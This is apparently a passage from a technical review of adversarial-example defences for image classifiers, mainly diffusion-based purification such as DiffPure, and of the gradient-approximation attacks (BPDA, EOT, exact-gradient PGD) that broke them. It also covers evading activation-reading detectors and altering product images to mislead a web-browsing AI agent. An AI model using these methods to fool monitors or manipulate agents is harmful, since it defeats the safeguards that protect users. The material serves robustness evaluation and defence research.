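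∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

The resulting change works for most draws instead of only one. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Diffusion purifiers take many steps and add random noise, so a proper test has to handle both.

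### Seven of nine defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their reported results held up. The better of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

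BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy at that limit from the reported 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues did not test exactly the same system, because they used a newer version of the PixelCNN for which a trained copy was available. Adding PixelDefend to the better adversarially trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust.

Obfuscated gradients can also undermine adversarial training. One of the seven defences recodes each pixel as a string of zeros and ones. Its designers trained the classifier on examples from an attack that worked poorly against this coding, so the classifier learned to resist only a weak attack. The designers reported 80% accuracy, but BPDA cut it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the recoding.

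BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. It also needed large changes to the images. The distortion Athalye and colleagues report corresponds to an L2 distance of up to about 4.0, whereas an average of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier. So Defense-GAN still seemed to provide some protection against an attack designed for it.

### Adversarial examples on the generator's own range

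Obfuscated gradients explain why the original tests were too weak. They leave open whether an accurate projection would remove adversarial examples if someone could test it properly. Athalye and colleagues answered this for Defense-GAN by searching over latent codes instead of pixels, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. Every candidate G(z) is an image that the generator can produce, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged. The attacker also has to differentiate through the generator only once, so the gradients no longer vanish. The attack found an adversarial example for every image. The average distance from the original was 46% greater than against the undefended classifier, or about 2.1 instead of 1.45.

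With a perfect search, these examples would also evade Defense-GAN's distance alarm.

The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search seldom recovers the exact code that the attacker used, so it moves the image to another point in the generator's range, where the classifier often gives the right label. The remaining protection therefore came from errors in the projection, and a more accurate search could have made the system easier to attack.

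In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues dealt with these errors by treating them as random noise and applying EOT. For each candidate image, they averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the classifier would probably be wrong even if the search ended at a slightly different point. With the same limit on the change, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% for the 20,000-step search that Athalye and colleagues had used. With the original 200 steps, results vary more from run to run, and the attackers had to try several amounts of noise for each image to bring accuracy down to 5%.

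Jalal and colleagues also asked how badly any defence of this type could fail. Suppose real images lie within η of the generator's range, and the attacker may move an image by ε. If the defence rejects anything farther than η from the range, the projections of the original and the attacked image are at most 2η + ε apart. They therefore searched for two latent codes whose images are within that distance but get different labels. This attacker is "overpowered" because it also controls where the defence's imperfect search ends, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0% under this attack. On photographs of faces, the attack found nearly identical pairs that the classifier labelled differently, but none of the pairs got different labels when the defence's actual search was included.

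They addressed this by training the classifier on such pairs. On MNIST, at an L2 limit of 1.5, this gave 96.3% robust accuracy, against 91.9% for the best earlier method. But raising the limit to 2.5 lowered accuracy only to 95.2%, while a standard adversarially trained classifier dropped from 89.9% to 76.1%. When a much larger limit helps an attack so little, that is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The reported tests used only projected gradient descent with up to 100 steps, so the result should be tested against a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

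### When the manifold is known exactly

A learned generator can produce images that don't occur naturally, so adversarial examples in its range might only show that it learned the wrong manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, ruled this out by using artificial data. They trained a classifier to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Projecting a point onto the correct sphere only requires rescaling it to that sphere's radius.

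A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. Projected gradient descent still found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The search rescaled each candidate to the length of its starting point, so it never left the sphere, and even a perfect projection onto the sphere would leave the misclassified points unchanged.

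Gilmer and colleagues also proved why errors this rare can be so close. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With n = 500 and 1% errors, the formula gives about 0.10. With one error in ten million it gives about 0.23, so a 100,000-fold reduction in the error rate only roughly doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, a patch covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most points are.

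On these spheres, most errors are "adversarial" in the sense that a small change would correct them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a detector cannot find a distinguishing mark of tampering. They are more cautious about real images. On MNIST, they constructed a set that covers 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So the theorem does not explain the network's weakness there, and a better classifier could be more robust without making fewer ordinary errors. Adversarial examples are not inevitable on the spheres either, since a simpler network with enough training data learned a perfect boundary.

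These results are consistent with Song and colleagues' claim that ordinary attacks move images off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that standard adversarial examples leave the manifold and that others exist on it, even when a generative model only approximates the manifold. Robustness to the examples on the manifold was closely related to how well the classifier handled new images. Projection might therefore help against examples off the manifold, but defending against those on it calls for a better classifier.

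### How researchers test defences now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a checklist based on these failures. Designers should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and attack the complete defence, including any purifier. They should check for the warning signs, use BPDA and EOT where they apply, confirm that more attack steps would not help, and try both gradient-free attacks and adversarial examples made for a similar model. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. If the defence rejects inputs, designers should report how many clean inputs it rejects at each threshold.

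*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all 13 recent defences they examined, most of which had come with adaptive tests. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that this kind of testing can't be automated.

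One of their methods is directly relevant to monitors that read activations. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and changes the input until its activations at some inner layer match that image's. Many detectors then find nothing unusual. The attacker doesn't have to minimise the detector's score, which may be hard to differentiate.

Researchers still want comparable results, so many use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its variety, fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run long enough. One of the four, Square Attack, needs no gradients. But *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many robustness tests still rely on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

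A fixed set of attacks is least informative for purifiers because it does not include a gradient approximation designed for the particular purifier. Gradient-free attacks, which should reveal obfuscated gradients, can also fail to do so. Carlini and colleagues found that randomised defences were the most common kind to defeat these attacks.

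## DiffPure: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

DiffPure's 2022 evaluation followed much of Carlini and colleagues' checklist for testing defences. The attacks targeted the complete system, using gradients computed through the purifier and averaged over its random choices. In these tests, DiffPure kept about 71% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, more than any adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. Later attacks lowered the figure to between 42% and 47%, a much smaller loss than PixelDefend's. Many newer purifiers build on DiffPure's design.

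### The procedure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, took existing diffusion models and used them without further training. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image x_a:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and t\* is a time between 0 and 1 that the defender chooses. The factor α falls from 1 at time 0, where the image is intact, to almost 0 at time 1, where only noise is left. At time t\*, α equals exp(−∫β(s)ds), where the integral runs from 0 to t\* and β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s.

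DiffPure then runs the reverse process from t\* back to 0 in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the score, which points towards more probable images. DiffPure moves the image a little in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, the classifier labels the image.

On CIFAR-10, t\* was usually 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this reduces the image to about 95% of its original contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, an attack at the usual limit of 8/255 changes each value by about 0.06, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change to any value.

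### Why noise should weaken an attack

Nie and colleagues justify the first step with a theorem about the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily one could distinguish samples of one distribution from samples of another. It is zero if the two are identical. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after the process has added noise up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Then

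∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only if p_t = q_t. More noise therefore always brings the two distributions closer together.

The theorem does not give how fast the divergence falls, but for a single image, the divergence between a noisy clean copy and a noisy attacked copy is α‖x_a − x‖²/(2(1 − α)). If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, this is about 52 at t\* = 0.1, about 4 at t\* = 0.3 and practically zero at t = 1. At 52, anyone who knew both the clean image and the attacker's change could tell the noisy copies apart almost every time. This is possible because the noise, though larger than the attacker's change at each value, is independent across values, while the attacker's change forms a pattern across thousands of them.

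At the noise levels DiffPure uses, the noise alone does not erase the attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *ADBM*. The reverse process was trained to start from noisy clean images, but DiffPure starts it from noisy attacked ones, which works only if the two kinds of image are close enough.

The theorem also matters for monitors, because q need not be a distribution of attacked images. Noise brings any unusual kind of image closer to ordinary ones, and the reverse process cannot restore the difference because it receives only the noisy image. Purified images therefore never give a monitor more evidence of an anomaly than the originals do, and usually give it less, whether the anomaly is an attack or a rare but genuine input.

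### The trade-off in t\*

A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. If the network's score estimate never exceeds a length of ½C_s, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s.

The first term is the size of the attacker's change ε_a. The second comes from the random noise and the third from the network's corrections. The last two terms grow with t\*, because γ is half the integral of β up to t\*. The constant C_δ depends on δ and on d, the number of values in the image, and is always larger than √(2d).

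The bound is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, the second term alone exceeds 26, while an L∞ attack at 8/255 has length at most 3.5 on the same scale. Li and colleagues point out that the bound also never falls below the size of the attack. It is lowest at t\* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing, so it explains why too much noise is harmful but cannot show that purification helps.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t\* rose. Accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell, with the best t\* between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much may cause the diffusion model to produce a realistic image of something else.

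### The results of 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 random test images, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 70.64% with one standard classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. They reported gains of up to 5.44 points over adversarially trained classifiers that used no extra data. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest gain at 4/255 was 7.68 points, from 35.50% with adversarial training to 43.18% with DiffPure.

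DiffPure also seemed to protect against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training, which mainly protects against the kind used in training. A classifier trained against L∞ attacks was 49.0% accurate under such an attack but only 4.8% accurate under one that slightly distorts the shapes in the image. With DiffPure, accuracy was 70.0% under the L∞ attack and 55.0% under the distortion attack.

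These results depended on the adjoint method, which computes gradients through a differential equation by solving a second equation backward along the same path. It needs little memory because the attacker doesn't have to store the intermediate steps. Attacks using these gradients were also stronger than BPDA, the standard attack on purifiers at the time, which left DiffPure with 81.40% robust accuracy.

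### Better attacks

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with back-propagation, the usual way to compute a network's gradients, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards. Back-propagating through the full purifier needed too much memory because it had so many steps. But a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed gradients through a shortened purifier and tested the resulting images on the full one.

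The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with EOT, run for 200 steps and averaging over 20 random draws at each step. It left DiffPure with 74.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it used adjoint gradients, and 46.84% when it back-propagated through the shortened purifier.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, worked on the vanishing gradients. DiffPure evaluates a deep network hundreds of times, so a signal from the classifier has to pass back through thousands of layers. DiffAttack adds a second source of signal. At several noise levels, it compares the noisy image on the way up with the partly denoised image at the same level on the way down, and pushes the two apart. The attacker maximises

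L = L_class + λ · L_dev,

where L_class is high when the classifier is wrong, L_dev is the average distance between the paired images and λ sets the balance. At high noise levels, the extra signal reaches the input through only a few denoising steps. Kang and colleagues reported robust accuracies more than 20 points lower than the adjoint attack's on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet.

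Later attacks used exact gradients through the full purifier. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, Li and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the steps or the draws changed this by less than half a point, so the attack had probably reached its limit. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used exact gradients, and scored each attacked image by averaging over 50 purifications. They measured an accuracy of 42.75% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

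The table lists results for DiffPure itself. In the classifiers' names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width. Du and colleagues used 510 CIFAR-10 images but only 100 from ImageNet, so their ImageNet figures could easily be off by several points.

| Dataset and classifier | Limit | Attack | Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L∞ 8/255 | BPDA with EOT | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% |
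| | | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| | | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| | | AutoAttack, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| | | PGD with EOT, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| | | DiffAttack, as first reported | Kang and colleagues | 46.88% |
| | | DiffAttack, rescored over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 61.57% |
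| | | PGD variant with EOT, exact gradients, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | L∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| | | PGD with EOT, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| | | DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | 45.31% |
| | | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L2 0.5 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 78.58% |
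| | | DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | 64.06% |
| | | PGD with EOT, exact gradients, one purification | Du and colleagues | 70.00% |
| | | The same attack, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 77.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 40.93% |
| | | PGD with EOT | Lee and Kim | 38.71% |
| | | DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | 28.13% |
| | | PGD with EOT, exact gradients, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 22% |
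| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | L∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 44.39% |
| | | DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | 31.25% |
| | | PGD with EOT, exact gradients, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 34% |

### Why the first figures were too high

Inexact gradients account for most of the drop. Lee and Kim's two PGD results differ by 27.5 points, and only the method of computing the gradient changed between them. The adjoint method gives exact gradients for a continuous process, but a computer runs that process in finite steps, and the errors add up. The shortened purifier is also an approximation, but its gradients are exact for a system that behaves much like the real one.

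BPDA is a weaker attack than exact gradients because it assumes that the purifier returns roughly its input, while a diffusion model regenerates much of the fine detail at random. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 86% robust accuracy under BPDA, about twice its accuracy under exact gradients. An older purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps had 49.8% robust accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients. Designers still rely on BPDA, though. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which introduces a purifier without randomness, uses it for the white-box tests.

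Randomness makes it hard to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image after 30% of purifications. The image will probably count as robust if it is tested with one purification, and almost certainly will if the label is chosen by majority vote over 50. But if any error in 20 purifications counts as a successful attack, the image will almost certainly count as broken, since the chance of 20 correct labels in a row is below 0.1%.

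An attack that stops at the first error may therefore stop at an image that the system usually labels correctly. If the tester then purifies the image again, it will probably count as robust. Kang and colleagues avoided this by continuing to optimise images that the classifier had already mislabelled. Early stopping may also partly explain why robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, which was designed for classifiers without randomness, but 46.84% under PGD.

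Too few purifications per image can also make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack's published robust accuracy of 46.88% is close to the later results, but apparently in part because its scoring was lenient. When Du and colleagues rescored DiffAttack's images with fresh purifications, robust accuracy rose to 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% with 50. They also attacked the same 60 images three times. The three results ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, and from 55% to 58% with 50.

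When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse process, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they concluded that randomness made DiffPure more robust. With exact gradients, Li and colleagues found a gap of less than five points: 45.83% for a random reverse process and 41.21% for a deterministic one. The classifiers and samplers differed slightly, but the comparison suggests that the randomness had mostly been hindering the attack.

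Memory limits led to many of these shortcuts. Back-propagation normally stores the internal results of every layer until it has computed the gradient, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five steps of a 2 GB diffusion model can take up to 25 GB. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB, but DiffPure uses about 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

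Gradient checkpointing, which was already several years old when DiffPure appeared, removes this memory limit. The attacker saves only the image passed from each denoising step to the next, which takes little more than a megabyte for 100 steps on CIFAR-10. To compute the gradient, the attacker works backward through the steps, recomputing each one and discarding its intermediate values before moving to the next. In Du and colleagues' tests, this doubled the computing time, but memory use stayed constant however many steps the purifier took.

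Even with enough memory, the attack is slow. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Needing this much computation encourages researchers to use small test sets and short attacks.

### What was left, compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure is clearly less robust than adversarial training. Lee and Kim measured 66.01% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design, nearly 20 points more than DiffPure, and the best model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%. On clean images, DiffPure is only a few points more accurate than some of these classifiers.

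Its L2 result held up better. At a limit of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58%, and Du and colleagues found 77.65% when they averaged over 50 purifications. A system that purifies each image once would keep 70%. The averaging is therefore part of the defence, and it makes every classification take 50 times as much computation.

The ImageNet results conflict. Lee and Kim found DiffPure almost level with the best adversarially trained classifier, at 38.71% against 39.11%, but their attack used only 20 steps. The 28% and 22% from the later attacks would put DiffPure well behind.

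Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier also does not help, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together than either did alone. Under Lee and Kim's attack, such a classifier kept 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps and 52.97% behind one with 200. The purifier therefore made the classifier worse, whereas PixelDefend had only failed to improve it. A likely reason is that the classifier had learned to handle attacked images but not the slightly altered ones that a diffusion model produces.

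DiffPure kept its advantage against unfamiliar attacks in better tests. Li and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on L∞ attacks, testing each defence with the kind of attack that works best against it. Under an L∞ attack, the classifier was more accurate, at 70.72% to DiffPure's 42.2%. DiffPure was more accurate under an L2 attack with a limit of 1 (60.8% to 28.98%) and under an attack that limits the sum of the changes (44.3% to 8.48%). Adversarial training would therefore be better for a defender who knows which attacks to expect, but there is some reason to prefer a purifier when the attacks are unknown.

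DiffPure also does well against attackers who cannot compute gradients. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it kept 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack, so it is another randomised defence whose weakness does not show up under a gradient-free attack. The figure is still relevant to a system whose purifier stays secret, as long as attackers cannot build a good enough copy.

### Newer purifiers

To correct the mismatch they had found in DiffPure, Li and colleagues trained the diffusion model further on attacked images, so that it learned to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 47.7%. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and reached 55.82%.

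A purifier can also add more noise and then pull the result back towards the input, so that it still shows the same object. When Lee and Kim tested such a purifier, the pull raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, because the input contains the attack.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pull, toward a random point a short distance from the input. Its noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure's measured the same way, so little of the image survives and most of the information about it has to come back through the pull. The purifier switches the pull off once the noise level is low, and the diffusion model redraws the fine detail. When Nguyen and colleagues left the pull on throughout, robust accuracy was close to zero.

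NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT was 59.52%, the highest of the purifiers in its comparison but below the 66.01% of adversarial training. On ImageNet, its reported accuracy was a record 44.23%, ahead of 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. The ImageNet attack is described as AutoAttack, but the figures listed for the other purifiers come from PGD with EOT, which is usually the stronger attack on random purifiers. NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.09% under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points higher than under PGD with EOT, so the ImageNet record may not hold under the stronger attack.

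Researchers have also begun to put diffusion purifiers in front of AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to choose one of five products on a shop page after an attacker had altered the photo of a wrong one. The changes were large, up to 64/255, and designed to survive image compression. With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly 85.0% of the time. With simpler filters that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, such as compression or coarser colours, it chose correctly at most 40.0% of the time. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and MagNet and DiffPure also did well against attackers of that kind.

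How much the purifier reduced accuracy on clean inputs depended on how it handled small details. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to the size their model was trained on, here 256 by 256 pixels. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, shrinking the images before purifying them lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying them in overlapping tiles at full size and taking a majority vote over 20 purified copies lowered it by 4.0 points.

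## What a diffusion purifier does to an attacked image

The usual explanation of DiffPure is that an attack pushes an image off the natural manifold and the diffusion model returns it to a natural image close to the original. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a precise version of this claim. If the model estimates the score exactly, the probability that purifying an image x produces the image x̂ is proportional to

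p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The first factor is larger for images that are common in natural data, and the second is larger for images close to the input. α comes from DiffPure's noising step and is about 0.9 at the usual setting for CIFAR-10. An ideal purifier therefore draws at random from the natural images around its input, so it may not choose the nearest one. Several groups have measured where real purifiers move attacked images.

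### Purified images end up further from the original

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual limit of 8/255 and found that purifying them with DiffPure's procedure moved them further from the originals. The average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any colour value rose from 0.03 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard score of visual similarity (1 for identical images) fell from 0.97 to 0.80. On ImageNet, the L2 distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. APE-GAN had also moved attacked digits away from the originals, but by much less.

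This shows that the purifier does not recover the original image. Even an ideal diffusion model would have to generate replacements for the details that the noise destroyed, and these would differ from the real details, so the result isn't evidence that the model is a poor one.

The attack contributes little to this increase in distance. Random noise of the same size had almost the same effect, raising the distance from 1.00 to 3.60. When Liu and Wei purified the same clean image repeatedly, the results scattered at an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. When they kept the purifier's random numbers fixed and varied the input by about 1.00, the outputs stayed within about 0.24 of their centre. They estimate that the purifier's randomness contributes about 170 times as much variance to the output as the change to the input.

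A monitor that measured the distance between an image and one purified copy would therefore mostly measure the purifier's randomness. Averaging many copies would help, but each copy requires another full purification.

A weaker version of the claim is that purified images are more natural as a group, even if each one is far from its original. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Purification brought the attacked set closer to the clean set, but this closeness did not predict robustness. When they increased the number of steps from 20 to 150 in a purifier that only denoises, without adding noise first, the FID to the clean images worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

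### What is left when the randomness is fixed

The standard attack on a random purifier averages its gradients over many draws, but the defender then purifies the image with a new draw. Liu and Wei removed this mismatch by using the same random numbers in the attack and in the test. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on attacked images from 71.9% to 23.7%, whereas averaging over 15 draws without fixing the randomness had lowered it only to 59.3%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They used an approximation, BPDA, for the ImageNet gradients because exact ones were too slow to compute.

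Averaging did so little because perturbations optimised for different random draws point in nearly unrelated directions. Two such perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Averaging raised the similarity to the best perturbation for a given draw to only 0.17.

A deployed purifier's accuracy would be 23.7% only if the attacker could predict its random numbers. MagNet got similar protection from choosing randomly among eight autoencoders, until attackers targeted all eight together. A diffusion purifier has far too many possible random draws for attackers to do the same. The 23.7% is better read as the robustness that remains when the draw is not secret.

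Liu and Wei attribute this part to compression. For a purifier f with fixed randomness, a clean image x and a small change η, they define the compression rate as

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

At DiffPure's usual setting, purification shrank random changes to an average of 0.231 times their original size. A change of 8/255 to the input therefore changes the purified image by about 1.8/255. The purified clean image may be far from the original, but the classifier usually still labels it correctly, and the purified attacked image is close to the purified clean one.

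This gives a way to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured how large a change the bare classifier could withstand around each purified clean image, then counted the images where that change was larger than the compressed attack. They predicted 26.0% accuracy and measured 23.7%. For the purifier that only denoises, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. For one with a deterministic denoising process, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. Some overestimation is expected, because the compression rate is an average over random changes and an attacker looks for changes that shrink less.

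The noising step shrinks changes by only about 10%, so most of the shrinking happens during denoising. In Liu and Wei's analysis, changes that point off the manifold shrink strongly, while changes along it hardly shrink at all. When they followed a random change through the denoising steps, it shrank quickly at first and then almost stopped, as expected if mainly the part along the manifold remained. The two-dimensional denoiser in the first section behaved the same way.

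### Smoothed, redirected or reversed

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how purifiers respond at each pixel. For each of five random noise patterns, the researchers added or subtracted 16/255 at every colour value, purified the resulting image ten times and averaged the outputs. They then compared each average with that of the unperturbed image. If the output at a location never changed by more than 2/255, they counted the perturbation there as removed. If it always changed by more than that, and in the same direction regardless of the noise's sign, they counted the location as smoothed. All other locations remained sensitive to the input.

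On Wang and colleagues' maps, more locations were smoothed than were free of the perturbation. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often weakens it or redirects it into a consistent change. This fits Liu and Wei's distances, but it is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues judged it from the maps without giving counts, and they used random noise instead of attacks.

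The method may also exaggerate the amount of smoothing. All five comparisons use the same baseline, which is an average of only ten random runs. If that average is too bright at some pixel, all five responses will show darkening there, whatever the purifier does with the noise. If single runs vary as much as Liu and Wei's ImageNet distances suggest, a ten-run average would typically be off by about 3/255, more than the 2/255 threshold.

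In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues optimised attacks through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the same images on eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attacks succeeded on between 58.0% and 96.2% of images, depending on the purifier. They succeeded on 63.6% against DiffPure, compared with 6.0% for attacks optimised on the bare classifier. Keeping the purifier secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker knows the classifier and can download any reasonably similar diffusion model. A simple averaging filter is too poor a substitute, since attacks optimised through one fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images.

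### Steering the diffusion model

If purifiers shrink most changes, a successful attack has to find changes that survive. Kassis and colleagues argue that attackers do this by turning the diffusion model against the classifier. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the model estimates the score correctly, but the model is a neural network, and an attacker can choose inputs on which it errs. At every denoising step its correction depends on the current image, so a change to the input alters the whole sequence of corrections. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient back through all the steps is therefore choosing an input x that maximises

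E[Pr(wrong label | x̂)],

where the average runs over the purified images x̂ that the model may produce from x. The outputs then follow what Kassis and colleagues call an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one.

Their theorem describes this as the attacker modifying the model's parameters, which is confusing because the weights never change. More important, the case against purification depends on the experiments, because the theorem identifies what the attack optimises but does not prove that a small change to x is enough to succeed or that the resulting images are unnatural. The attacker could also steer the model towards a natural image that the classifier mislabels.

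Kassis and colleagues first corrected errors in earlier attack code. For example, a widely used library rounds the time steps, so an attack could compute gradients at slightly different steps from those the purifier took. With the corrections, ten attack steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05%, with each final attacked image purified once. An earlier evaluation had reported 62.11%.

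### One run, repeated submissions and a vote

Purifying the final image once gives a poor estimate of how often that image fools the system, as the rescored DiffAttack results showed. It also doesn't account for repeated attempts. A spammer whose message fails can resend it, and the purifier will use new random numbers.

Kassis and colleagues therefore also counted an image as broken if the classifier mislabelled any of ten purified copies. As a better defence, they proposed labelling several purified copies and taking the majority label. The table gives the results for attacks at the usual L∞ limits and for a different kind of attack, explained below. The guided purifier pulls each image back towards the input during denoising. On ImageNet they used eight copies instead of ten.

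| Purifier and dataset | Clean images, majority vote | Attacked, every copy must be right | Attacked, majority vote | Smooth attack, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| Guided purifier, CIFAR-10 | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.8% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |

For the figures in the third column, the attack checked a new set of ten copies at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so it had up to 1,000 chances per image. If each chance had a 0.1% success rate, the attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 chances 63% of the time. This is a reasonable model of someone who can submit endless variants of a phishing page, but it does not measure how reliably any one image fools the purifier. The majority vote is a better measure of that, and its 39.45% is close to the 42.75% that Du and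 colleagues found by averaging over 50 purifications.

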